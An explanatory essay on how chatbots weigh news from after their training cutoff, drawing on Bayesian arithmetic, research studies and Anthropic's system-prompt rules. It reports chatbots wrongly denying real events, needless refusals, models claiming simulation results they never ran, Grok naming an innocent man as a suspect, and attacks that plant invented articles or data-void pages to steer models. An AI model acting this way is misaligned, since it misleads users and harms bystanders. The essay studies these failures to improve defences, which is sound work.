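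A model should also expect more unfamiliar details the more time has passed since its cutoff. Suppose an article names the holders of 20 offices that each change as often as the papacy, independently of one another. Eighteen months after the cutoff, there is only about a 2% chance that all 20 are the people the model remembers. A long article from 2026 with nothing unfamiliar in it would therefore be stranger than one with an unfamiliar name for the US defence department, which Copilot treated as a sign of forgery.

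### Does an unlikely name make a report less credible?

One objection is that even if a new pope was fairly likely, Robert Prevost was not. If a model assigns him a 1% chance of winning any conclave, the chance that a conclave took place and he won it is less than 0.2%, which makes the 69% seem far too high.

But someone inventing a story about a new pope also has to choose a name. If Prevost had a 1% chance of being elected and inventors would also choose him 1% of the time, his name doesn't help distinguish a real election from a hoax. If inventors tend to choose well-known front-runners, an obscure name is slight evidence that the report is true. For the same reason, people readily believe a newspaper's list of winning lottery numbers, although any particular set was extremely unlikely.

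This doesn't work when the unlikely detail is one that people would tend to make up. Hoaxers have more reason to invent the capture of a president than the election of a little-known cardinal, so a report of the capture has a lower likelihood ratio, and the claim also starts with a low probability.

### How much evidence a surprise needs

The report of a new pope would need a likelihood ratio of about 41 to reach a probability of 90%, and a report of the event with a prior probability of 0.1% would need about 9,000. News coverage can provide that much evidence. Four independent reports, each ten times more likely if the event is real than if it isn't, have a combined ratio of 10,000.

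Several reports are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency story provide little more evidence than the agency did. Similarly, when a single user pastes in several articles, the later ones add little, because someone willing to forge one article could forge them all. A model without search might therefore reasonably remain unsure after reading many sources from one person, but it should not become more confident that the event never happened.

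A question can be evidence that the event it mentions happened. People ask why the United States captured a president far more often after a capture than when none has happened, so a model should give such a question some weight. The question alone may not be enough to overcome a prior of 0.1%, and in that case the best response is to search, or to abstain if the model can't search.

### When missing memory counts

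In most of the denials with a published argument, the model treated its lack of a record as proof that the event hadn't happened. Bayes' rule shows how large this error is. Suppose a model would remember 98% of papal elections from before its cutoff. For a claimed election in 2019, the chance of having no memory of it is 2% if the claim is true and close to 100% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.02.

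For an election after the cutoff, the ratio is 1. If the model wrongly uses 0.02, the odds of 2.2 fall to 0.044 and the probability drops from 69% to about 4%. The user would then need evidence 50 times as strong to undo the mistake.

The error grows if the model repeats it with each report. Three independent reports of a new pope, each with a ratio of 10, should raise the probability from 18% to more than 99%. If the model applies the factor of 0.02 to every report, each one has a net ratio of 0.2 and counts against the claim. After three reports, the probability is about 0.2%. This may partly explain why some users found that ChatGPT and Copilot didn't change their answers as the evidence accumulated, although nobody has measured how those models weighed it.

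A model is often unsure whether its training text covers a particular date. It can allow for this by averaging. Let *q* be the probability that the event, if real, fell within the period its training covers. The ratio for having no memory is then roughly

*q* × 0.02 + (1 − *q*) × 1.

If *q* is 50%, the ratio is 0.51, and the 69% falls only to 53%. Even if the model is 90% sure that it should have seen the event, the ratio is 0.118, and the 69% falls to about 21% rather than 4%. A small doubt about the cutoff should therefore make a large difference.

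The figure of 98% is also too high for most events. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of questions about news from before February 2023 and 47% of questions about news from then to December 2024, all before its stated cutoff. These questions asked for details, so the model may have known of some of the events without knowing the answers. Still, for a minor story from the last year or two of the training data, a ratio of 0.5 may be more accurate than 0.02. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tested models trained on historical text, also notes that a model may be unable to recall an event that was in its training data.

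A model's knowledge may extend past its stated cutoff, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that it can't extend past the model's release date, apart from anything the operator adds to the system prompt. If an event happened after the release date, the model's lack of memory of it is no evidence that it didn't happen, even if the model is unsure of its cutoff.

### Training a model to tell plans from results

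When researchers test a model's forecasts on past events, they tell it to answer as though its knowledge ended on an earlier date, so that it won't use what it knows about the outcome. Models often fail at this. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 may mention Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022.

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B to judge whether an answer respects a given cutoff date. GPT-5.4 first wrote short critiques, each based on a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, and each ending in a verdict of "right" or "wrong". They then trained the Qwen models to produce these critiques.

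For encyclopedia-style claims, GPT-5.4's instructions allow an answer to say that an event was scheduled, announced or expected if people knew this before the cutoff. If the event took place after the cutoff, the answer may not say that it happened.

In one example, a model had to list facts about the Tokyo Olympics as of 1 January 2020. According to the critique, the model could say that the opening ceremony "was planned for" 24 July 2020, but not that the torch relay "began" on 26 March 2020, because on 1 January the relay was still to come. The organisers postponed the relay two days before it was due to start, and it began a year later. A model that reports a plan as a result can therefore get the facts wrong as well as the tense.

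The training cut the share of answers to questions about unexpected events in which the 7B model gave away the date of a later event from 77% to less than 1%. A model could score zero by always answering "I don't know", so this drop is limited evidence of improvement. The encyclopedia task also measured accuracy, which rose from 62% to 66% while the share of claims that relied on later knowledge fell from 22% to 14%. When Ding and colleagues used critiques that checked facts but ignored dates, neither figure improved. So the training seems to have taught the model something about dates that ordinary fact-checking didn't.

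The distinction between plans and results also applies to news, but a model in use has to consider two dates, its cutoff and today. If an event was scheduled for before the cutoff, the model's memory should normally include the result. If the scheduled date is later than today, the event is still to come. If the date falls between the cutoff and today, the model should describe the event as having been due to take place and look for a report of what happened. Ding and colleagues did not need this last case because they treated the cutoff as the present.

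Some of Ding and colleagues' results also show that an unexpected event can become easier to predict as it approaches. GPT-5.4 gave the exact date in 50% of cases when the cutoff was one day before the event, but in only 7% when it was 30 days before. The researchers interpret this as difficulty with fine distinctions of time, but part of it could be legitimate forecasting. For example, one question asks when rescuers freed 12 boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. The rescuers began bringing the group out on 8 July 2018 and finished on 10 July, so on 9 July "tomorrow" was a sensible guess.

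### Unexpected postponements

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether models could also ignore the indirect effects of later events. In one example, they asked models to assume it was 2019 and say which year UEFA had scheduled Euro 2020 for. The expected answer is 2020, because nobody in 2019 knew that a pandemic would delay the tournament to 2021. A model that answers 2021 has used later knowledge without mentioning it.

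Three models told to ignore later knowledge gave the earlier answer to about 82.5% of questions that asked for a changed fact directly, but to only 19.2% of these indirect ones. Models trained to reason before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, compared with 12% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used the same questions to test short additions to the prompt. In *self-recall*, the model first writes one sentence stating its supposed cutoff. In *question-recall*, it writes one sentence about relevant earlier facts and their years. These are the percentages of indirect questions for which each model chose the answer that fitted the earlier date:

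| Instructions | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore later knowledge | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 32.6 | 25.1 | 61.2 |
| The same, with self-recall | 53.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| The same, with self-recall, then question-recall | 58.6 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the models to retrieve later facts. In one example, a model that was supposed to know nothing that happened after 2004 wrote that YouTube had launched its programme for paying creators in 2007, then chose 2007 as its answer. The instruction made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already trained to reason, so the result doesn't conflict with DeepSeek-R1's good performance.

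Some of the expected answers are doubtful forecasts. One question is which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, which football officials moved from Morocco to Equatorial Guinea after Morocco asked for a delay because of Ebola. For a model whose knowledge ends in December 2009, the expected answer is Morocco. But officials didn't choose Morocco until January 2011, so the model couldn't have known the original plan either.

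Another question, put to a model in 2015, is whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the United Kingdom in 2021. The expected answer is "yes", on the grounds that nobody knew the result of the 2016 referendum. But Parliament passed a law in December 2015 requiring a referendum by the end of 2017. A model with that information should have answered "probably", because a vote was coming but its result was unknown.

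### Why ignoring later events is the wrong habit for news

Both studies test whether a model can keep track of a date and reason from what people knew then. That ability could help it estimate what has probably changed since its cutoff. Self-recall might also lead a model to treat its knowledge as old, although Asai and colleagues didn't test it on recent news.

However, the models succeed by disregarding true information from after a date, which is close to the opposite of what a chatbot needs to do when it reads the news. Neither study asked the trained or prompted models whether a report of a later event was true, so neither shows how these methods affect models' denial of real events.

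Some of the questions treat denial as the right answer. For a model whose knowledge ends in 2004, the expected response about YouTube's programme is "Never launched". Asai and colleagues also used 900 historical events to build a test that asks whether an event "ever occurred". The correct answer is "No" if the supposed cutoff is before the event.

This makes sense in an exercise that treats the cutoff as the present, since an event from 1789 had not yet occurred in 1785. But a real chatbot always runs after its cutoff, so it would have no basis for answering "No". Training a model on such questions without explaining the difference might teach it to treat having no memory of an event as proof that it didn't happen. Ding and colleagues' questions about unexpected events are safer in this respect, because the correct response is "I don't know".

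### Are scheduled changes easier for models to accept?

If models weighed evidence well, they would accept reports of scheduled and likely changes more readily than equally good reports of surprises. No published study appears to have tested directly whether they do. *LLMLagBench* can't answer the question because it excludes scheduled events. Its makers rejected a question about when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022, for instance, but accepted one about when Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive.

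ChatGPT denied a surprise event, the capture of Maduro, and the result of a scheduled one, New York's mayoral election. These two published cases are too few to show which kind of event models deny more often.

A useful experiment would keep the office and the source the same and vary how the change came about. One report could describe a president losing a scheduled election, another a resignation, and another an arrest by foreign troops, each paired with an invented report of the same kind. Researchers could also vary the stated date. A model should accept a reported resignation more readily as the date gets later. It should accept a reported election loss much more readily once polling day has passed, but later dates should then make little difference. A model that showed neither pattern would not be using the date to judge what is likely.

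### Do models reason with probabilities at all?

Bayes' rule is a standard for judging a chatbot's answers, however the model produced them, so it applies even though a chatbot normally answers without stating any probabilities. If a model becomes less willing to believe that there is a new pope when it learns that more time has passed, it has made a mistake.

Experiments suggest that models respond to evidence, but too weakly. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) gave base models short texts, such as one in which a speaker likes reading social observers and then names a favourite author. They measured how much the remark about social observers shifted the model's prediction between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and compared this with the shift Bayes' rule required, given the model's own probabilities.

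Larger models followed the rule more consistently, but every model changed its probabilities too little on average. Qwen 2.5 14B shifted the logarithm of the odds by about 48% of the required amount, and smaller models shifted it by less. At Qwen's rate, a report in the pope example that should multiply the odds by 10 would multiply them by only about 3, raising the probability from 18% to 40% instead of 69%. This is only an illustration, because Imran and colleagues didn't test news reports or finished chatbots. They also suspect that the unlikely wording of their evidence contributed to the weak response.

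Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested small open models on real news from after October 2023. They showed the models 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item, and compared how each model changed its estimate with how human forecasters on Metaculus changed theirs. When the models gave their estimates on a scale from 1 to 10, they matched the direction of the human change in only 22% to 35% of cases. Part of the mismatch comes from the scale, because a model that can move only in steps of about ten percentage points can't copy a human change of two points.

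When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, the best model matched the humans in 49% of cases. Adding all the earlier news items reduced this to 44%. The models were therefore better at judging a direction than at giving numbers, but they didn't combine several reports well, and a model often has to do that to accept a surprising event.

Newer models can do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented classes of protein, giving them all the probabilities they needed to identify one from experimental results. Without reasoning, the models' estimates were far off. In simple cases, reasoning made them almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as an ideal Bayesian calculation did. In harder cases that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well once it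 could run code. Models that couldn't run code sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run.

Consistency across conversations is a bigger problem. When Filbry and colleagues asked models for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in only 10% of scenarios. The probability a chatbot states in one conversation may therefore reveal little about how it will treat the same event in another.

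Filbry and colleagues supplied the probabilities, but a model reading news has to estimate how much time has passed, how often such changes happen, how reliable the report is, and whether it should remember the event. If it treats having no memory of a post-cutoff event as strong evidence against the event, it will reject a true report even if its arithmetic is perfect.

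## Can invented stories pass as recent developments?

If a model stops treating its lack of memory of a recent event as evidence that the event didn't happen, it will deny fewer real events, but it will also lose an easy way to reject invented ones. Suppose a user tells a model with a 2025 cutoff that Portugal abolished its income tax last month. The model's training text shows only that the tax existed at the cutoff, which doesn't count against the claim. Invented deaths and resignations cause the same problem, since the training text would describe someone who died last week as alive.

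A model can still use what it learned in training to detect some invented stories. Governments rarely abolish income tax, so a report that one has done so starts with a low probability. The model can also check a story's claims about earlier years. If the politician who supposedly resigned last week died in 2010, the model has good reason to reject the report. But many invented stories are plausible and accurate about the past, and the model needs other evidence to judge those.

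### Claims about events a model doesn't know

Many recent stories continue older ones, so a model may know a subject well even when a claim about it concerns something after the cutoff. For their experiment on persuasion techniques, Guo and colleagues therefore questioned GPT-4o mini, which has an October 2023 cutoff, in two stages. They first asked it when each of 20 news events happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and which facts it could recall. The model reported no knowledge of eight, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore.

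The researchers then asked the model to judge 800 invented claims about those eight events and name the basis for each verdict. It reported that it had no reliable basis for 398 claims and enough general knowledge to judge 370. The share of claims without a reliable basis was 55% to 63% for four of the events, including the Olympics and the bridge, but only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, because the Forum has long attracted conspiracy theories. A model can reject the claim that the Forum implants microchips without knowing what happened at that year's meeting.

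Without a briefing, GPT-4o mini rated true claims only 0.28 points more believable on the seven-point scale than invented ones for which it had reported no basis. The gap was 1.27 points where it had reported general knowledge. The full briefing on persuasion techniques widened the smaller gap to 1.66 points, though part of that increase may have come from the model recognising GPT-4o's style.

Some of the difference between the two groups comes from how the researchers formed them. The model reported general knowledge when it judged its knowledge sufficient to refute a claim, so it was likely to rate those claims lower. The grouping also relies on the model's account of its own knowledge, which can be badly wrong. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts in a test but got only 36% to 37% right, compared with 27% for guessing.

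### How models checked 92 invented stories

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write 92 news stories, each containing at least one falsehood. Some described impossible events, such as the basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining his old team after his death. Others described unlikely events, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, or misstated a detail of a real event, such as the date of a tennis final. The researchers told the models that it was 1 August 2024 and asked whether each story was accurate. GPT-4o rejected 36 of its own 47 stories, accepted nine and gave no verdict on two.

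The researchers also split the stories into separate claims. GPT-4o checked 697 claims from its own stories (165 true and 532 false), first from memory and then with up to five Google results per claim.

| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 67.9% | 38.7% | 71.6% |
| Wrong | 2.4% | 14.5% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
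| Undecided | 10.9% | 17.6% | 55.8% | 15.6% |

Across all the claims, search reduced the undecided share from 45% to 16% but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. With search, GPT-4o rejected far more false claims than it had from memory, but it also accepted more than twice as many. It did worse on true claims, rejecting 24 with search compared with four from memory.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. A search rarely turns up a direct refutation of an invented event, because journalists don't usually report that something didn't happen. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search found nothing, and 64 of those verdicts were correct. The researchers suspect that it treated the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false. That inference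 works well when three-quarters of the claims are false, but a similar one led a fact-checking system to reject the genuine video about the construction accident.

Local news was especially hard to check. Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct verdict with sound reasoning on 80% of claims from local stories, compared with 39% of claims from national and international stories. The study doesn't separate events before the models' cutoffs from later ones. The models also date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current chatbots.

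### When nobody asks whether a story is true

The models in those experiments were asked to judge the claims. Zhang and Stadie also tested the effect of invented articles on models that were forecasting share prices and the answers to prediction-market questions. They put one invented article in the model's context with four genuine passages. Of the forecasts that had originally gone against the article, 82% of those about share prices and 74% of those about prediction-market questions switched to the direction it supported.

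A new genuine article in the same position changed far fewer forecasts, altering 22% of decisions about shares compared with 64% for an invented article. The comparison shows that the models gave a lot of weight to a single unconfirmed report. They didn't necessarily prefer invented articles, which were more relevant because a model had written each one for a particular question.

In the simplest forecasting system, the models gave the invented event as their reason for 95% of the forecasts, and only 6% of their explanations questioned whether it had happened. Yet when asked directly, the same models had called nearly all the invented articles fabricated, along with almost half of the genuine ones. They did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was invented, picking the right one 94% of the time. The models could therefore often identify the most doubtful passage, but they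 couldn't tell how doubtful a passage had to be before they should reject it.

Several invented articles can make a model very confident. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a forecasting model put the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025 at 15%. After reading five invented articles about Tether's finances, it raised this to 95%, called them "recent confirmed developments" and explicitly gave less weight to how rarely such things happen. Genuine but misleading coverage also made its forecasts much less accurate, so it seems to have overvalued any evidence on the right subject.

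### Does a recent date make a false claim more convincing?

The obvious test would give models two versions of a false claim, identical except that only one is dated after the cutoff, and compare how often they accept each. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The closest study is *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). The researchers wanted a model that would treat any fact in its instructions as true, which would be useful for safety tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on documents about thousands of invented facts, then tested it on new ones. It stated many of these as its own knowledge, but it was more likely to attribute facts about events after its cutoff to the prompt. The researchers think this is because it had no prior knowledge of those events.

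A model can write "according to the information provided" and still rely on the claim, so attribution alone doesn't show doubt. The earlier and later facts also differed in more than their dates. In one reply, however, the trained model dismissed the true fact as outdated, which shows how the possibility of change can lead a model to reject a correct memory.

In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, models ranked the same passages higher when only their dates were made newer. But the models were judging how relevant each passage was to a search, not whether it was true.

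There is better evidence on whether models believe a claim more readily when it appears in a document than when a user simply asserts it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on common-sense and maths questions. Models that had been right kept their answer 41% of the time on average when a user asserted a wrong one, compared with 31% when the wrong answer came from a document. Models were also slightly more likely to accept a correction from a document than from a user (90% versus 87%). *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly found that models objected less to false statements from a textbook than to those from a friend.

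Newer models respond to descriptions of a source too. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude models exam questions they could answer, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when the user stated it as a personal belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Relying on such a description is reasonable if it is accurate, but a model without search usually can't check.

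None of these three studies used recent events. The models had usually learned something relevant to the questions. With a post-cutoff event, they have no memory of it to weigh against a document, so the source could matter more for news. But ChatGPT and Copilot rejected reports from well-known newspapers, so a model that generally prefers documents may still reject a true one.

### Before and after a correction

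In Full Fact's 2026 trial, 33 of the 39 major errors came before the charity published its fact checks. Of the six that came after, five repeated an earlier error and the other was Grok's denial that Mamdani was mayor.

Every model that had accepted the fake picture of a broken aircraft window corrected itself after the fact check came out. In other cases, Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected themselves. But two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, after Full Fact had debunked it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also kept calling genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

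The fact checks probably caused many of the improvements, since the chatbots cited them. But the trial had no claims without a fact check for comparison, so some answers might have improved anyway as more coverage appeared.

Most invented stories never get a fact check. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, chose 56 subjects with little reliable coverage, published one page of their own about each, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in 31% of the answers, usually as a cited source, and only 26.8% of the material the chatbots cited or used came with a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. Reliable coverage can also be scarce for the first few hours of a breaking story, when false accounts appear online before any official information.

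Chatbots have more to check a claim against when its subject is well covered. For Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026), a journalist asked the three chatbots about the terms of a "Geneva Accord" that had supposedly delayed American strikes on Iran. All three correctly replied that there was no such agreement. This was an easy test, because the journalist mentioned in the question that the accord might not exist.

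### How the harm depends on the setting

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the harm of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*, which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one are equally harmful, the model should accept any claim that is more likely true than not. If accepting a false claim is nine times as harmful, the model should accept only claims with a probability above 90%. If a report made the election of a new pope 69% likely, the model should accept the claim in the first case but not in the second.

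When someone casually asks whether a minister has resigned, either error usually does little harm, and the next news bulletin will correct it. The model can rely on a decent report and name its source.

Errors can be much more serious in an emergency. If a model rejects a true report that smoke from a factory fire is toxic, people may go outside and breathe it, whereas accepting a false report may only keep them indoors for an afternoon. The model should therefore pass on such a warning even on fairly weak evidence, while making clear that it is unconfirmed. But other claims about an emergency can need much stronger evidence. Grok endangered an innocent man when it named a retired banker as the suspect in Charlie Kirk's killing, while leaving out the name would have done readers almost no harm.

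An agent that acts on a false belief can cause a loss before anyone notices. Suppose an agent manages investments and reads that a company's chief executive has resigned. If the story is invented, the agent may sell shares at a bad price. If the story is true and the agent rejects it, it may keep the shares too long. Either error could be expensive, but waiting a few minutes for confirmation often loses little money. If a pharmacy's agent reads that a medicine is contaminated, rejecting a true report is clearly worse than believing a false one, and the agent can pause sales while it checks, which is easy to reverse. A general rule that agents should be sceptical is too simple, because the right amount of evidence depends on the action and whether someone can undo it.

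The operator may not notice the harm from false acceptance either. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, the invented articles barely changed the average accuracy of the forecasts, because some of them happened to support the correct outcome. An operator who monitored only accuracy could miss that someone else was steering the system. One system had a supervising component that flagged weak sourcing in 29% of the affected runs, but it could replace the forecast only when its confidence was high, which was rare.

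### Should a model be sceptical by default?

A good argument for scepticism is that people who invent stories can choose which systems to target and keep trying until one accepts the story. A true report stays true whether or not a particular chatbot accepts it, and the evidence for it usually grows. Doubting a true report may therefore only cause a delay, whereas a payment or public accusation based on a false one can be hard to take back. A popular chatbot can also repeat the same falsehood to thousands of people, many of whom will take its answer as confirmation.

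Scepticism also works well when most incoming claims are false. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested GPT-4o on claims that professional fact checkers had rated. Among the claims it was willing to classify, it was right about 80.45% of those from after its cutoff and 72.57% of the earlier ones. Fact checkers mostly examine falsehoods, so a model can score well by calling unfamiliar claims false. That is a likelier explanation for the higher score than better knowledge of the later claims. In the large collection of fact checks that Guo and colleagues analysed, 76% of the claims were rated false and 4% true. Assuming that unfamiliar claims are false might be reasonable for a service that checks rumours, but not for one that summarises newspapers.

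General resistance to new information can also lead a model to reject true claims. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggested answers 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from an apparently trustworthy source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. In half of these questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so Opus also rejected useful corrections. Instructions that made models less deferential to users tended to make them less responsive to good sources too.

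The reasons for scepticism mostly justify withholding acceptance, which a model can do without denying the event. If it says it can't confirm a resignation and then searches, it avoids both endorsing an invention and telling a well-informed user that they are wrong. For a major event with plenty of coverage, the search will often settle the question. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture without searching, then confirmed it two days later after a search.

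This works less well for a local accident or a story that broke ten minutes ago, since the search may find nothing or only the invented version. Yao and colleagues also found that a model that sensibly abstained can switch to a wrong verdict after a poor search. Abstaining too often makes a model less useful, and GPT-4o declined to classify 43% of the claims in the study by Saju and colleagues. Some systems can't really abstain. A website that screens posts for misinformation has to leave a post up or take it down while it waits for evidence, so its operator has to decide which error to risk.

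## Which instructions and designs help a model accept real updates and refuse invented ones?

The simplest way to stop a model from denying a real event is to state the event in the system prompt. A general rule about later events covers more cases. Search and further training also cover more, but they require more resources. Anthropic's published prompts show how it has used the first two remedies since 2024. The prompts contain no measurements, so the evidence that any instruction worked is mostly indirect.

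### Stating particular facts

In May 2025, Anthropic added a passage about the American election to the system prompt of its new Claude 4 models. It told Claude that Donald Trump had defeated Kamala Harris in November 2024 and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), an archive of the prompts for Claude's website and apps, shows which of these models received it:

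| Model | Date of prompt | Stated end of knowledge | Passage on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | October 2024 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | May 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | January 2026 | No |

Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Claude had needed the passage because it would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, both because of its training cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Willison (2025) similarly wrote in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that models had become so good at saying Trump lost in 2020 that the prompt had to be emphatic that he won in 2024.

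If he is right, Claude learned to reject a false claim of victory and then rejected a similar claim that was true. This explanation is plausible, but neither post describes a test of it.

Cutoff dates don't fully explain which models received the passage. Sonnet 3.7's knowledge ended before the election, so it needed the passage most, but its prompt didn't include it. Opus 4.6 received the passage, although its stated cutoff came four months after the inauguration. The reason could be thin coverage of the months before the cutoff, since the training text would contain years of articles rejecting Trump's claim to have won in 2020 but only a few months of articles about his second term. Anthropic may also have just copied the passage from one prompt to the next.

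Willison attributes the passage's removal from the Opus 4.7 prompt to that model's later cutoff. Sonnet 4.6's prompt already lacked the passage two months earlier, and that model's cutoff was only about six months after the inauguration.

Claude Opus 5's notice about the June 2026 export-control suspension works the same way. In it, Anthropic tells the model not to deny the suspension, links to its own statement, warns that things may have changed since, and asks Claude to look for newer information when it can search. The notice is still in the newest entry, dated 9 November, of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the prompt in English.

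The passage on Trump had no such warning. It called him the current president, which will become false when someone else takes office. A model still in use then would have an outdated answer in its instructions.

The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) doesn't include the suspension notice. That model's stated cutoff is the end of June 2026, so its training text may cover the suspension on 12 June but not the return of access on 1 July. Without a notice or a search, its answers could still describe the suspended models as unavailable. A model may therefore need a notice even when its training text covers part of a story.

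Such notices cover only what the operator foresaw. Anthropic could predict questions about the presidency and its own products, but nobody writing a prompt in December 2025 could have listed Maduro's capture. Adding every major story afterwards would require constant editing and lengthen the prompt. Models also tend to bring up whatever is in their prompts, which is why, according to Willison, Anthropic told Claude to mention the election only when it was relevant.

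Many users never get the notices. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the introduction to the current prompt pages, the updates don't apply to developers who reach Claude through its API. The published versions also cover only some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, in which the model carries out tasks for the user.

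A notice helps a model accept a true event but does little to help it refuse an invented one. It also works only if the model can tell the operator's text from an imitation. Anthropic warns Claude that users can add text to their messages and present it as Anthropic's, and tells it to treat such text with caution. Claude should therefore trust a forged notice about an invented suspension no more than any other statement from a user.

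### A general rule for later events

Developers can give a model a general rule for treating any claim about the time after its cutoff. In its July 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic asked the model to answer as a well-informed person from April 2024 would when talking to someone from the current date. This standard is sensible because someone out of contact since April 2024 would expect to have missed some news and wouldn't call a later newspaper a forgery.

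That description evidently wasn't enough, because in September 2024 Anthropic added that Claude should never describe events that might have happened after its cutoff as unverified or as rumours, and should just mention the cutoff. In October it also told Claude not to suggest that such events were inaccurate or had only allegedly happened. Claude could discuss an event as the user described it, without confirming or denying that it had happened.

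Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it to stop. On that reading, Claude was already dismissing real news as rumour in 2024, and may have expressed the same doubt in milder words after its developer first told it not to.

The February 2025 prompt for Sonnet 3.7 dropped the explicit ban, and the Claude 4 prompt restored a version of it in May. In the newest Opus 5 prompt, Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search". When asked who currently holds an office, it should give the most recent name it knows, say that this may be out of date, and suggest a web search.

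A small wording change made the rule fit the published denials better. In May 2025, the rule covered events that "occurred" after the cutoff. By February 2026, it also covered events that "might have occurred" after the cutoff. A model that treats Maduro as still in power won't classify his capture as something that occurred, so the earlier wording might not apply, whereas the later wording requires only that the capture could have happened.

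A model that follows this rule will neither deny Leo XIV's election nor endorse Paul VII's, but it will give the same reply to both, however good the evidence. If a user without search pasted in the ABC News report, Claude would still say it can't confirm the election, although one decent report of a new pope already makes it more likely than not that the pope has changed. Read literally, the rule would also stop Claude from rejecting a claim that Switzerland invaded France in July 2026.

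The rule also doesn't cover events shortly before the cutoff, where training text is already thin. Telling the model that its cutoff is earlier can help. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude 4's training data ran to March 2025, but the prompt put the end of its reliable knowledge in January. Willison guesses that this may keep Claude from answering confidently from incomplete information about February and March. It should also reduce mistaken denials, because the model has less reason to treat a missing record from those months as evidence that an event didn't happen. However, Claude may decline to confirm things from February that it does know.

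Other instructions can work against the rule. The Claude 4 prompt also included warnings that a user's message might contain a false assumption, which Claude should check if uncertain, and that users who correct Claude are sometimes wrong. Both warnings are true, but a model without search can only check an assumption against its stored knowledge. Neither warning appears in the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5.

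It's hard to measure how much the rule contributes. In LLMLagBench, Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost every question about later events, probably without this rule. The researchers likely used the API, where Anthropic's prompt doesn't apply. They let the model answer "I don't know", which may have helped, but much of Claude's caution seems to come from training.

Google advises developers to restate the current year and the model's cutoff. This gives the model the two dates it needs, but the model must still work out what follows from them. Anthropic's rule also specifies what the model should say, which is safer if the model can compare dates but doesn't act on the result. The dates alone may not be enough, since Gemini once mistook the correct date for part of a test.

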